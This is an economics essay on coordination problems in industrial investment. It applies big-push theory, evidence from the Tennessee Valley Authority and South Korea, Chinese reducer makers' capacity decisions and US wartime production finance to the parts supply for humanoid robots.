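The two firms in the example could sign a contract. If the robot maker promises to pay for at least 200,000 reducers a year, the reducer plant cannot lose money. The contract also has to fix the price, because once the robot plant exists, a reducer maker without competitors could raise its price by up to $200 before the robot maker went back to the old parts. An increase of $100 would eliminate the robot maker's annual gain.

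A contract moves risk from the reducer maker to the robot maker, but it does not create customers for robots. With new reducers, the robot plant needs to sell about 41,700 robots a year to break even. If it sold only 10,000, it would lose $190 million, plus any payments for reducers it had promised to buy but did not need. Rosenstein-Rodan's guarantee has the same weakness. It costs little if the plan works, but the guarantor has to pay if everyone has overestimated final demand.

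Common ownership goes further, because a single owner cares only about the combined profit. The two plants together cost $290 million a year and earn $8,000 per robot, so they break even at 36,250 robots. At 38,000 robots, a single owner would gain $14 million, but if the firms were separate, the robot maker would lose $22 million while its supplier gained $36 million. Two separate firms could reach the same result by agreeing on a lower reducer price. Fanuc, Figure and Tesla produce some of their own parts in-house.

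Rosenstein-Rodan illustrates common ownership with Allyn Young's example of an underground railway. Fares alone would not have paid for the line, so the first company dropped the project. Another company bought the land and houses along the route, built the line and covered the shortfall from the rise in property values. Young hinted that this gain might not benefit society, because other districts lost residents and property value. Similarly, part of a new reducer plant's profit may come from sales taken from existing plants.

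An investor could also build one plant and wait for another firm to build the second. If the reducer plant opened three years before the robot plant, it would lose $90 million, then earn that back over the next year and a half, ignoring interest. The wait might be short, since a robot maker could expect a profit of $50 million a year once the reducer plant existed. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the bad outcome in their model may disappear if firms decide one after another, but they still consider simultaneous choice the better description.

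The objection seems strong for two well-informed firms. They could talk, sign a contract or merge, and with $110 million a year at stake, they have good reason to. Coordination is much harder when dozens of suppliers need one another and none of them knows how many robots will sell. A planner would also find it hard because, as Ciccone and Matsuyama point out, somebody has to choose which parts to develop first, which takes detailed technical knowledge that a government is unlikely to have.

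Imports can remove the problem for a single country. If foreign plants already sell the better reducers at the same low price, the robot maker can build alone and gain $50 million a year. But Rodríguez-Clare notes that imported inputs may arrive late or with the wrong specifications, so firms have to keep large stocks, and that many inputs are services, such as machine repair, that have to be nearby. Ciccone and Matsuyama retell the story of a factory in a backward area that failed through endless small difficulties, such as waiting for tools, repairs and missing materials. Imports also can't help if no country has enough reducer capacity, because someone then has to build the first large plant.

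### History or expectations

If both outcomes are possible, either an economy's history or expectations may determine which one occurs. Krugman (1989) compared these two explanations in *History vs. Expectations*. Firms may go where suppliers and customers already are, or where they think other firms will go.

Krugman's model has two industries. Productivity is constant in one and rises with employment in the other, so all workers can end up in either one. If workers could move at no cost, their starting point would not matter and they would all go wherever they expected the rest to go. If moving is costly, a worker has to compare the two industries' future wages, which depend on where other workers will be by then.

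Let x be employment in the growing industry above or below the point at which both industries pay the same. Let q be the value to a worker of being in the growing industry rather than the other one. In the simplest version of the model,

dx/dt = γq and dq/dt = rq − βx.

Here r is the interest rate, β is the rise in the wage for each additional worker in the industry, and γ measures how quickly workers can move. If r² is greater than 4βγ, the economy heads steadily towards whichever industry is ahead at the start. If r² is smaller than 4βγ, the paths spiral around the middle, and from a range of starting points the economy can reach either outcome, depending on what people expect.

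Expectations therefore matter more when investors are patient, the benefits of a larger industry are strong and resources can move quickly. Robot production today probably benefits strongly from scale, but resources move into it slowly because new plants take time to build and fill with skilled staff. Robots that could build factories quickly would raise γ and make it easier for an optimistic forecast to become self-fulfilling.

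Delays in the benefits weaken this effect. In *History and Coordination Failure*, Adserà and Ray (1998) studied a similar economy with two sectors. They found that if the benefits of a larger sector arrive even slightly late, and its growth does not harm the other sector, the long-run outcome resembles the one that short-sighted people would produce, however far ahead people actually look. A robot maker faces such a delay if cheap reducers arrive only some time after the orders that pay for the new plant, which gives it another reason to let its rivals order first.

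### Tennessee and South Korea

Real programmes of coordinated investment are rare, and they are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe the same region without the programme. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, studied one of the largest, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US Congress created this corporation in 1933 to modernise one of the country's poorest regions, covering 163 counties. It built dams that supplied cheap electricity, as well as roads, a 650-mile canal and flood defences. The federal government spent about $20 billion on it (in 2000 dollars) between 1934 and 2000, almost three-quarters of it between 1940 and 1958. At its peak in the early 1950s, the subsidy was worth about 10% of a typical household's income.

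Kline and Moretti compared the Authority's counties with those that would have belonged to six similar authorities, which Congress had considered but never approved. They also used two other comparison groups, and checked that the counties had followed similar trends in the two decades before the programme. Between 1930 and 1960, the Authority's counties gained jobs in both farming and manufacturing relative to the others. In 1959 Congress made the power system pay for itself, so federal subsidies fell sharply. By 2000 the farming gains had disappeared, but manufacturing employment was still growing faster than in the comparison counties. A temporary push had produced lasting local growth, as the coordinated-investment model predicts.

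The national results were less favourable to the model. Kline and Moretti estimated that the new infrastructure raised national manufacturing productivity by 0.3%, and that the programme's long-run benefits were worth $23.8 billion against costs of $17.3 billion. All of the net benefit came from the infrastructure. Factories in the valley also gained from being near one another, but losses in the regions that activity had left cancelled out this gain, much as Young had suspected in the railway example.

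The gains and losses balanced because a given percentage increase in the density of manufacturing raised productivity by about the same percentage everywhere. If there were a critical size, a region close to it would gain more from additional factories than other regions lost. Kline and Moretti found no sign of this and concluded that their evidence casts doubt on the usual case for subsidising poor regions. But they studied the benefits of having other factories nearby, not whether a parts plant can get enough orders, which may come from anywhere in the country. They also had to estimate the national figures with an economic model, since they had no comparable country to measure against.

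South Korea attempted something closer to Rosenstein-Rodan's plan. From 1973 to 1979, its government promoted a group of heavy and chemical industries, including steel, machinery and shipbuilding, that supplied one another and the rest of manufacturing. In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), Nathan Lane compared these industries with the rest of manufacturing before, during and after this period. The promoted industries expanded more, and industries that bought their products also benefited. Many of the gains lasted after government support ended. For robots, the gains to buyers are the most relevant finding because they suggest that supporting parts suppliers can help the firms that use the parts.

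Lane's comparison cannot show on its own how much the whole country gained, since the promoted industries may have drawn money and workers away from others. It also cannot easily separate the effect of starting many industries together from that of giving each one cheap credit. Murphy and colleagues argue that coordination should make such support cheaper, because each new industry helps make the others profitable. In the reducer example, the robot maker would need a subsidy of $50 million a year if it built alone, but none if the reducer plant were certain to be built.

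Even in South Korea, known for its exports, domestic demand accounted for 53% of the growth in industrial output between 1955 and 1973, according to figures that Murphy and colleagues cite. Exports still gave Korean factories buyers whose income did not depend on whether the country's own investment plan succeeded. A worldwide expansion of robot production would have no outside market, so the final demand would have to come from the users of robots.

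## Precision reducers and the parts supply for humanoid robots

Several reducer makers now face the same choice as the one in the earlier investment example. They must build a plant or wait, without knowing how many robots will sell. Their accounts show how much capacity they added as orders grew, what happened to their prices, and why one postponed a plant after raising the money for it.

### Three kinds of reducer

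A reducer with a ratio of 100:1 lets a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute turn a joint 30 times a minute, with up to 100 times the turning force. Three designs dominate:

- In a planetary reducer, a central gear drives several others around the inside of a toothed ring. With 20 teeth on the central gear and 80 on the ring, the ratio is 5:1, so makers often stack two or more stages. Several gears share the load, which suits a robot's thighs.
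- In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc around a ring of pins. A disc with 39 lobes inside 40 pins moves by one lobe per turn of the shaft, a ratio of 39:1. It tolerates shocks well. The Japanese firm Nabtesco is best known for the RV reducer, which adds a planetary stage.
- In a strain wave or harmonic reducer, an oval plug bends a thin toothed cup so that it touches a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, the cup falls two teeth behind per turn of the plug, a ratio of 100:1. The result is light and compact, with almost no play, which suits wrists. The main makers are Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan and two Chinese firms, Leaderdrive and Laifual.

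Making a strain wave reducer involves heat-treating steel, cutting fine teeth and fitting thin bearings. Laifual holds the key dimensions to within 0.005 mm, less than a tenth of the width of a hair. Small flaws matter because the reducer's steel cup bends twice with every turn of the motor. At 3,000 turns a minute, it bends 3.6 billion times over the 10,000-hour minimum life that Laifual quotes.

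Faster machining has removed part of the delay. Laifual's cutting method takes less than 15 minutes to machine a core part that used to take two to three hours. Testing is harder to speed up. A 10,000-hour test at normal load takes about 14 months, and even if a sample passes, the next 100,000 units may not be as good. Laifual considers a model ready for mass production once more than 80% of a batch passes inspection, so a new line may scrap or rework a sizable share of its output.

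Robot makers have reason to be strict about reducer reliability. If a humanoid has 20 reducers and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. In *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), Gu Jinghai of EYOU, a Shanghai firm that makes complete robot joints, says that a single failed joint affects the whole workflow.

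### How many humanoids today's suppliers could equip

Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated the world's yearly output of each robot component and divided it by the number used in a low- to medium-priced humanoid. For example, factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and such a robot uses six, so that output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

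| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws or lead screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

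Ordinary bearings, batteries, wiring and cameras would run out much later. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras made each year.

The ceiling of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025. But reaching it would take every planetary and cycloidal reducer in the world, so the practical limit is lower. Hands as complex as those of Tesla's current Optimus could raise the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would hold back early growth, because warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require such hands.

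The figure for strain wave reducers may be too high. It is based on world output of about 12 million a year, but the three best-known makers have capacity for fewer than 5 million. Harmonic Drive Systems accounts for about 3.5 million of that, according to a broker's estimate in 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026). If the true output were 6 million, strain wave reducers would also run out at 500,000 humanoids, or at fewer for designs that use them in nearly every joint.

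Reducer makers can expand production because they work to micrometre precision, rather than the nanometre precision of chip making, and do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. They estimate this would support 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5–15 million a year.

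They then imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so construction would take up much of 2028. They consider a rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would require unusual luck. Their wartime comparisons suggest somewhat higher numbers. Reducer makers' current plans would already support the lowest range, but anything higher depends on how those companies respond to the surge in demand.

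### What the ceilings leave out

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. They leave out robots that help to build robots because these would matter only after many capable machines were in use, though they expect such robots to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. They also leave out the effect of much more capable AI directing the expansion.

A small version of this loop already exists among parts suppliers. Laifual uses robot arms to load its machine tools, and the arms it sells contain its own reducers. In 2025 it sold 56 automated workstations, at about $64,000 each, in which its arms feed metal-cutting machines. One buyer, a maker of parts for robot arms, automated ten machines this way. Laifual still buys the cutting machines and the motors for its arms from other firms.

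Repairs have the opposite effect, because a large fleet would compete with new robots for parts, and the ceilings do not account for this. If robots moved around the clock and needed new reducers every 10,000 hours, maintaining a fleet of about 570,000 would use up a supply sufficient for 500,000 new humanoids a year. This example exaggerates the problem, since real joints rest part of the time and many reducers outlast their rating.

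Cost is less of an obstacle to replacing the reducers. At Laifual's average price in 2025, a set of 20 strain wave reducers cost about $1,700. The income from a robot earning $20,000 a year, as in the starting example, could easily cover the cost if a new set were available and the repair did not take long.

### New firms and falling prices

The Japanese firm Harmonic Drive Systems once dominated the Chinese market for strain wave reducers. In 2013 Leaderdrive began to offer cheaper ones with shorter delivery times, and it displaced Harmonic Drive within several years. By 2025 Harmonic Drive supplied 4.4% of the market, compared with 27.5% for Leaderdrive and 21.4% for Laifual, according to 钛媒体's *绿的谐波们，困于价格战*, an article about the industry's price war.

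Leaderdrive's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, stayed above 40% until 2023. After Tesla showed a prototype humanoid in October 2022, the prospect of a robot with 14–20 strain wave reducers, instead of the three to six in an industrial arm, attracted new competitors, including a maker of car bearings and a maker of small gears. The investment firm Bernstein, cited by 钛媒体, estimates that Leaderdrive's average price fell from 1,900 yuan (about $280) in 2017 to 1,100 yuan in 2024.

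Laifual's average price fell even lower, from 795 yuan in 2023 to 571 yuan in 2025, while its sales rose from 115,000 reducers to 292,000. The price fell partly because Laifual shifted to smaller models, which need less material, and partly because it cut prices to win customers. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* describes this as giving up margin for market share, with Laifual holding 21.4% of the Chinese market by volume but only 12.9% by revenue.

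Laifual's costs are falling too. 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026) reports that between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the company's cost per reducer fell from 482 to 351 yuan as shipments doubled, and its gross margin on reducers and other metal parts rose from 20.7% to 29.6%. Learning from experience probably explains only part of this. Laifual's cumulative output grew by little more than half between the two periods, so learning alone would have to cut costs by almost 40% with each doubling of cumulative output, twice the common rate. Fuller use of the plant, more work done in-house and changes in the product mix probably contributed.

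So far, growing orders have made reducers cheaper for robot makers. This more than meets the second condition for self-sustaining growth, that suppliers can expand without large price rises. But humanoids were still a small part of these suppliers' business. Laifual's market share implies that China's robot industry bought about 1.4 million strain wave reducers in 2025. Even if every humanoid built that year had contained 20 of them, all from that market, humanoids would have used less than a quarter of the total. Demand for factory arms and other machines kept the reducer plants running, much as sewing-machine makers once supported toolmakers.

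Low prices also hurt investors. Laifual lost 171 million yuan in 2025 on sales of 261 million, according to Bamboo Works' *Laifual seeks 147 million in Hong Kong IPO*. The industry cannot yet pay for its expansion from its own earnings and needs money from new shareholders.

### Plants built on orders and plants built on forecasts

Laifual has expanded as its orders have grown. Quamnet reports that its capacity rose from 39,600 reducers a month at the end of 2025 to 64,800 by July 2026, and that it had orders for more than 400,000. Those orders would take about six months to fill at the new rate. Laifual had used 95% of its capacity in the first half of 2026, so it had little choice but to expand or turn customers away.

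Laifual plans a more speculative next step, another plant that would make 800,000 reducers a year and roughly double its capacity. It set aside about 55% of the proceeds of its share sale for expansion. Existing orders would fill the new plant for only six months. No customer has promised enough orders to fill it, so shareholders will bear the loss if humanoid sales disappoint.

Leaderdrive has already been through one such disappointment. It sold shares in Shanghai in 2020 and used the money to build capacity for 500,000 reducers a year. The project was complete in 2024, when demand for industrial robots was weak. In a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, 绿的谐波 (2026), as the company is called in Chinese, gave these figures:

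| Leaderdrive's strain wave reducers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at year-end | 400,000 | 590,000 | 640,000 |
| Output | 206,000 | 252,000 | 434,000 |
| Share of capacity used | 52% | 43% | 68% |

In December 2024 Leaderdrive raised another 1.4 billion yuan for a plant that would add a million reducers and 200,000 motorised joint units a year. In January 2026 its *2025 年年度业绩预告* (绿的谐波, 2026) forecast that profit for 2025 would at least double, and noted that leading humanoid customers were moving beyond the research stage. But by the end of May Leaderdrive had spent only 6% of the new money, and in July it postponed the plant from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. It had enough money to continue, with about 1.76 billion yuan in cash and financial investments at the end of 2025, but preferred to fill its existing plant first.

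If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the ceiling of 500,000 a year in about two and a half years, around the middle of 2028. Leaderdrive's new plant would then open some months too late for robot makers. Denain and Rivière expect slower growth, to about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, and at that pace the delay would do less harm.

Customers gave Leaderdrive little reason to hurry. Its revenue grew by 47% in 2025, but the money customers had paid in advance fell by 71% to 3.3 million yuan, less than 1% of the year's sales, according to another part of the reply by 绿的谐波 (2026). A robot maker can say it expects to need 200,000 reducers without paying anything, and if it then sells fewer robots, the supplier is left with the idle plant.

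Some firms are building before large orders arrive. In October 2026, the Chinese company Fulin Precision announced a plant to make 2 million robot joints a year, when it was still delivering them in small batches, as 王 reported in *机器人减速器上市公司持续推进产品研发* (2026). At 25 joints per robot, that would be enough for 80,000 humanoids a year. Robot makers shipped just over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026). EYOU sold 95,000 joints in 2025 and expected to ship more than a million in 2026. Robot dogs and factory arms need joints too, but these two firms alone were planning for a much bigger market than existed.

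Fulin limited its risk by dividing the project into two stages. The first costs 250 million yuan, and the second depends on demand. He Li, a fund manager whom Wang interviewed, recommends that suppliers across the industry take this approach by distinguishing between sample requests, customers' production forecasts and firm orders, and by adding capacity in stages as customers test the parts and buy again.

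The Taiwanese firm TBI Motion has begun to ship humanoid parts in small batches (Liao, 2026, *TBI Motion taps humanoid robot demand with small-batch shipments*), while Zhenhua Bearing in Shanghai has moved on to volume supply (Gasgoo, 2026, *Zhenhua Bearing's Robot Joint Bearings Enter Volume Supply*). Chinese factories made 44.4% more robot reducers in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate output would triple in three years, faster than Denain and Rivière's baseline requires, although some of the growth may replace Japanese production.

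### Why a supplier might wait

Building a reducer plant is risky because it commits the supplier to a particular design while humanoid designs are still changing. Robot makers have not agreed on where to use strain wave reducers, planetary reducers or screws, so old stock can lose value quickly. Leaderdrive had written off 22% of the value of its inventory by the end of 2025, mainly because newer versions had replaced unfinished and finished products. It is now developing planetary reducers and roller screws, and it plans to spend 100 million yuan on an assembly system that can switch between models. For such a supplier, flexible equipment may be a better investment than a larger plant. Standards could eventually reduce this risk by letting several customers buy the same part. China has revised its standards for strain wave reducers for the first time in over thirty years, and the changes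 take effect in April 2027, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026).

Successful customers can also become competitors. In 2025 the robot maker Unitree reportedly bought about 70% of the strain wave reducers for its robots' upper bodies from Leaderdrive, but it also develops its own motors, reducers and joints to cut costs and improve its designs faster. According to 虎嗅网, a complete production line for one precision part makes little sense for a firm that sells a few thousand robots, but may pay off for one that sells tens of thousands. Leaderdrive's orders from another customer fell in 2024, when that customer bought some of its robots finished instead of building them, and rose in 2025, when it went back to building them.

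This seems to be the opposite of what Stigler expected in a growing industry, but a robot maker that passes the critical size on its own no longer needs a specialist to pool orders from several firms. Self-sustaining growth does not depend on who owns the reducer plant, as long as somebody builds it. But a specialist that expects to lose its largest customer will build less, and the customer may take years to learn to make reducers. Laifual says that no established humanoid maker can yet design and mass-produce its own strain wave reducers.

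Thin margins make the decision harder. Suppose Leaderdrive's postponed plant sold a million reducers a year at the 2024 price of 1,100 yuan and a 33% gross margin, close to the company's margin in early 2026. If we ignore the joint units and all overheads, the plant would earn back its 1.4 billion yuan in about four years. At 43% of capacity, Leaderdrive's rate in 2024, earning it back would take at least nine years. If competition pushed the price down to Laifual's 571 yuan without a similar fall in costs, the plant would lose money on every reducer.

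Suppliers also have to consider one another's plans. If Leaderdrive, Laifual and their smaller rivals all build for the same expected boom, prices may collapse even if humanoid sales grow well. Harmonic Drive Systems is expanding cautiously, and *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) finds that mass production of humanoids is already running ahead of proven demand. But a firm that waits too long to expand may lose its customers to one that didn't wait. Both risks are present in the same market, where Laifual's factory is full and Leaderdrive has postponed a plant.

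These reasons for waiting would weaken if robots became really useful. Customers could then afford to pay in advance, and even a plant built for an imperfect design might earn back its cost before that design was replaced. Leaderdrive's caution in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of how it would act in a surge like the one Denain and Rivière imagine. It is better evidence of how it would act in the years before a surge, when suppliers would need to build the spare capacity that lets production rise quickly.

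### China's suppliers and the attempts to build another chain

The firms in this market are close together. The founder of EngineAI, a robot maker in Shenzhen, told Tao and Zhang that the company can find about 80% of its core components within 10 kilometres. Gu reported that joint makers around Shanghai can get almost everything they need in China, including magnets and circuit boards. Both were speaking to a state newspaper at a trade fair, so they had reason to emphasise the strengths of Chinese industry, but their accounts match Marshall's description of an industrial district. A robot maker with suppliers nearby can test a new part within days.

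Many of these suppliers developed alongside the car industry. Zhang Guibing, who runs the carmaker Chery's robot business, estimates that about 70% of automotive capabilities can transfer to robots. The city of Wuhu alone has 3,000 to 4,000 car-parts suppliers. In Wuxi, a firm that forges car parts now also makes housings for EYOU's joints. Such a firm takes less risk than a new reducer plant because it can go back to making car parts if robot orders fall.

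Robot makers outside China can reduce their dependence on this network mainly by developing parts in-house or buying them from Taiwan. American firms tend to develop key parts themselves, while Chinese firms rely more on local suppliers (Shen, 2026, *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem*), although Unitree shows that the division is not strict. American humanoid makers are also turning to Taiwan, where suppliers are moving from single parts to complete actuator modules, which combine a motor with its reducer and controls (Lin, 2026, *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China*). The Taiwanese firm Apex Dynamics already reports that planetary reducers, one of the two scarcest types, are leading its growth (Liao, 2026, *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers*).

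Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems also remains an important supplier. If the broker's estimate is right, it can make more than twice as many strain wave reducers as Leaderdrive and Laifual combined. But its custom and miniature models can cost 7,000 to 8,000 yuan each, over ten times Laifual's average price. Part of that gap exists because special models cost more than standard ones. Still, 20 of these special models would add more than $20,000 to the cost of a robot.

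A second supply chain would protect robot makers against export bans and other interruptions, but it could also keep costs high while the market is small. In the investment example, a reducer plant had to sell 200,000 units a year to cover its costs, so a market of 300,000 could support only one. If buyers divided their orders equally between a plant in China and another in Taiwan, each would sell 150,000 and lose money unless governments or customers paid for the duplication. Once the market passed 400,000, both could survive, and competition between them might bring prices down.

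## Wartime production with guaranteed buyers

During the Second World War, the US government took on the kind of risk that makes reducer suppliers hesitate. It paid for factories, promised to buy what they made and accepted the loss if demand disappeared. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, reports that the yearly output of military airframes (aircraft without their engines) rose more than fortyfold by weight between 1940 and 1944, which is equivalent to doubling about every nine months.

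### Who paid for the plants

At first, officials expected private firms and banks to finance the expansion. In June 1940 Congress cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax within five years instead of sixteen to twenty, because a short emergency would leave them with plants they didn't need. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Congress met the manufacturers' main demands in October, but many firms and banks still thought the risk too high.

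Bossie and Mason (2020), in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*, explain why half-measures failed. The faster tax write-off covered $6.5 billion of investment, but mostly in safe projects with an obvious peacetime use, which firms would probably have built anyway. Under another scheme, the government promised to repay the cost of a plant in 60 monthly instalments, starting when it was complete. The firm still had to borrow the money first, and its bank had to worry that the plant might not work or the war might end early.

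The Defense Plant Corporation, which the government set up in August 1940, solved this problem by owning the factories itself. In one early case, Wright Aeronautical needed a new plant to fill an order for 12,000 aircraft engines. If Wright had borrowed the money, the company would have been in serious financial trouble when the orders stopped. Had they continued, the government would in effect have repaid the loan, and Wright would have kept a factory it had not paid for. The corporation therefore built the plant and leased it to Wright for one dollar a year.

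The government eventually provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants. The Defense Plant Corporation approved projects worth nearly $9 billion across all industries, according to the chairman of its parent agency (Henderson, 1946, *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*). By the end of the war, the Defense Plant Corporation owned 10–12% of the country's industrial capacity, according to American Affairs.

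The same method also worked for synthetic rubber, an industry that had barely existed. By early 1942 Japan had captured the source of 97% of America's natural rubber, which had been so cheap and good that few firms had developed a substitute. The corporation spent $700 million on 51 plants, and output rose more than thirtyfold between 1941 and 1945. In steel, by contrast, existing firms made most of the investment. Bossie and Mason conclude that the state had to do more the further an industry moved from what it had made before the war. Humanoid parts would be closer to aircraft than to steel, because suppliers know how to make them but have never made them in nearly the numbers needed.

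### Machine tools, propellers and car makers

New factories needed lathes, drills and grinding machines before they could make anything, so a shortage of machine tools threatened every other programme. Toolmakers were reluctant to expand because most were small, specialised firms, and they remembered that the army had cancelled its contracts without warning after the First World War.

The Defense Plant Corporation ordered machine tools before anyone knew which factory would need them. For a $10,000 lathe, it advanced the toolmaker $3,000. If a factory then bought the lathe, the toolmaker returned the advance. If no buyer appeared, the corporation paid the remaining $7,000 and put the lathe in storage. Toolmakers could therefore start work months earlier than usual. Bossie and Mason cite an estimate that this took six months off the production of a four-engine bomber.

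The corporation ordered about $1.9 billion of tools in this way, and Henderson put its final net spending on them at less than $3 million. The guarantee cost as little as Rosenstein-Rodan had hoped his own would, because there were wartime buyers for the tools. The 30% advance is also far larger than the advances Leaderdrive gets from its customers.

Some parts suppliers resisted new competitors even when demand was guaranteed. Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps in early 1940 that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers and would not help other firms make them. Two companies made practically all the shock absorbers for landing gear and held all the patents. Such firms were happy to enlarge their own plants, but officials often had to press them hard before new suppliers could start production. A reducer maker with a strong market position might behave the same way during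 a robot boom, since new competitors would bring down the high prices that a shortage allows.

Car makers had the engineers and the experience of mass production that the aircraft industry lacked. But in 1940 they were enjoying their best sales since 1929, and none would convert its factories and lose customers unless its rivals did the same. The government ended this coordination problem by decree, stopping passenger car production after January 1942. The companies had said that only 10–15% of their machine tools could make munitions, but by June 1942 they had converted 66%.

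That figure covers all war production, including trucks and tanks, which are more like cars than aircraft are. Car firms made more than half of the horsepower of wartime aircraft engines, but only Ford and one division of General Motors assembled whole aircraft on a large scale. Much of this work took place in new buildings. Time reported in 1940 that William Knudsen, the General Motors executive who helped to run the production programme, wanted the industry's "mass-production brains" in factories built and tooled for the job. He never expected car assembly lines to turn out planes. Ford's huge bomber plant at Willow Run and the Buick and Studebaker engine plants were all new. The car industry therefore often converted its management and engineering staff to war work rather than its factories.

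### How long the build-up took

Even with the money secured, a new plant took two to three years to reach full production. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives these averages:

| Project | Months to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 (first acceptable aircraft after 18) |
| Working plant switched to another type of aircraft | 28 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Car-engine factory converted to aircraft engines | about 23 |
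| Expansion of a working plant | 21 |

Converting a car-engine factory was no faster than building a new engine plant, because both had to wait for special machinery. Equipment took 61% of the money that the Army Air Forces supervised, and buildings took 35%.

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had delivered a plane. Production through the first year of war relied on older factories, which had the capacity partly because Britain and France had paid to enlarge them in 1939 and 1940. Those foreign orders may have brought the peak of American output forward by as much as a year. The speed of a surge in robot production would likewise depend on plants ordered before it began.

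Today's factories can be converted faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car assembly plant takes 6–10 months, and that Ford converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars in 8–10 months. But the Louisville plant still makes cars, from parts that suppliers already knew how to produce.

### Did the pressure make factories more productive?

Between January 1942 and the wartime peak, the aircraft industry's working hours and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft it produced grew 3.5-fold. The industry was therefore producing about 40% more aircraft per hour and per square foot, even as the aircraft got bigger. But the military sent its orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so high productivity may have caused the large orders instead of the other way round. This weakens the case for treating such figures as proof that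 firms learn by doing, as economists have long done.

Ilzetzki (2023) separated the two in *Learning by Necessity*, using monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants that made 83 models on 204 production lines. Ilzetzki predicted the demand facing one bomber line from the output of all the other bomber lines in the country. The military chose between bombers, fighters and transport planes based on how the war was going, so a sudden need for bombers raised a plant's orders for reasons unrelated to how well the plant was run.

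When demand for a production line's aircraft rose by 1%, the line's output per hour worked rose by about a third of a percent within a year. If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling orders would raise productivity by about 26%. In plants that were already running their equipment for an unusually large part of the week when the war began, the gain in output per hour worked was 60% larger than in less busy plants, and the gain in output per combined unit of labour and capital was twice as large.

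The busy plants had more to gain from changing their methods because they could not add another shift. They were more likely to replace hand-building with production lines, although the evidence is only suggestive. They also shifted about 10% of their working hours to outside suppliers in the six months after a rise in demand, and were better at limiting absenteeism and turnover. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". It suggests that a reducer factory running at full capacity, such as Laifual's, may be able to produce more than its rated capacity. Managers of a half-used factory have little reason to look for such gains.

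The evidence from shipbuilding is less encouraging. American yards needed fewer and fewer working hours to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, and this became a textbook example of the learning curve. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) uses archival records of the yards' investment and the ships' quality to re-examine the case. The estimated rate of learning is much lower when the calculation includes investment, because added equipment explains a large part of the labour saving that had been attributed to experience. Some of the saving also came at the expense of quality.

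The aircraft result holds up better against the first of these objections than the second. It barely changes when Ilzetzki allows for each plant's spending on equipment. The data also treat every major design change as a new model, so a switch to a simpler aircraft isn't counted as a gain in factory productivity. But hours per plane don't measure whether hurried workers built the planes badly. A reducer supplier could also raise output by rushing the work, leaving robot owners to pay for repairs.

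### When the orders ended

By the middle of 1943, the United States had a substantial surplus of machine tools, which had been scarce two years earlier. Many plants never ran at full capacity. One factory in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and completed only two transport planes by the end of the war. In 1944 the military cut its aircraft programme, and employment in the plants that the Army Air Forces supervised fell by more than 20% before the war ended.

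*PRODUCTION*, a Time article from the Korean War, reports that after the previous war the government sold 300,000 surplus machine tools at 15 cents on the dollar, and production of new ones slumped for five years. When rearmament began, toolmakers needed two years to work through their orders, partly because they had to make tools for themselves first. The guarantee had protected them against unsold stock during the war, but not against later competition from the machines they had already sold. Robots are also durable goods, so a state that bought millions of them in an emergency could later depress the market by selling them off.

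Synthetic rubber did better. The government kept most of the plants and continued to fund research, which by the late 1940s had produced a rubber that could compete with natural rubber. The government sold the plants in the mid-1950s at a small profit. Temporary support led to a lasting industry here because the product became good enough for ordinary customers to want it.

### Wartime growth rates applied to robots

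Denain and Rivière use such episodes to estimate how quickly robot production might grow if robots suddenly became very useful. They compare the annual growth factor of output before and after a jump in demand. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
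| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
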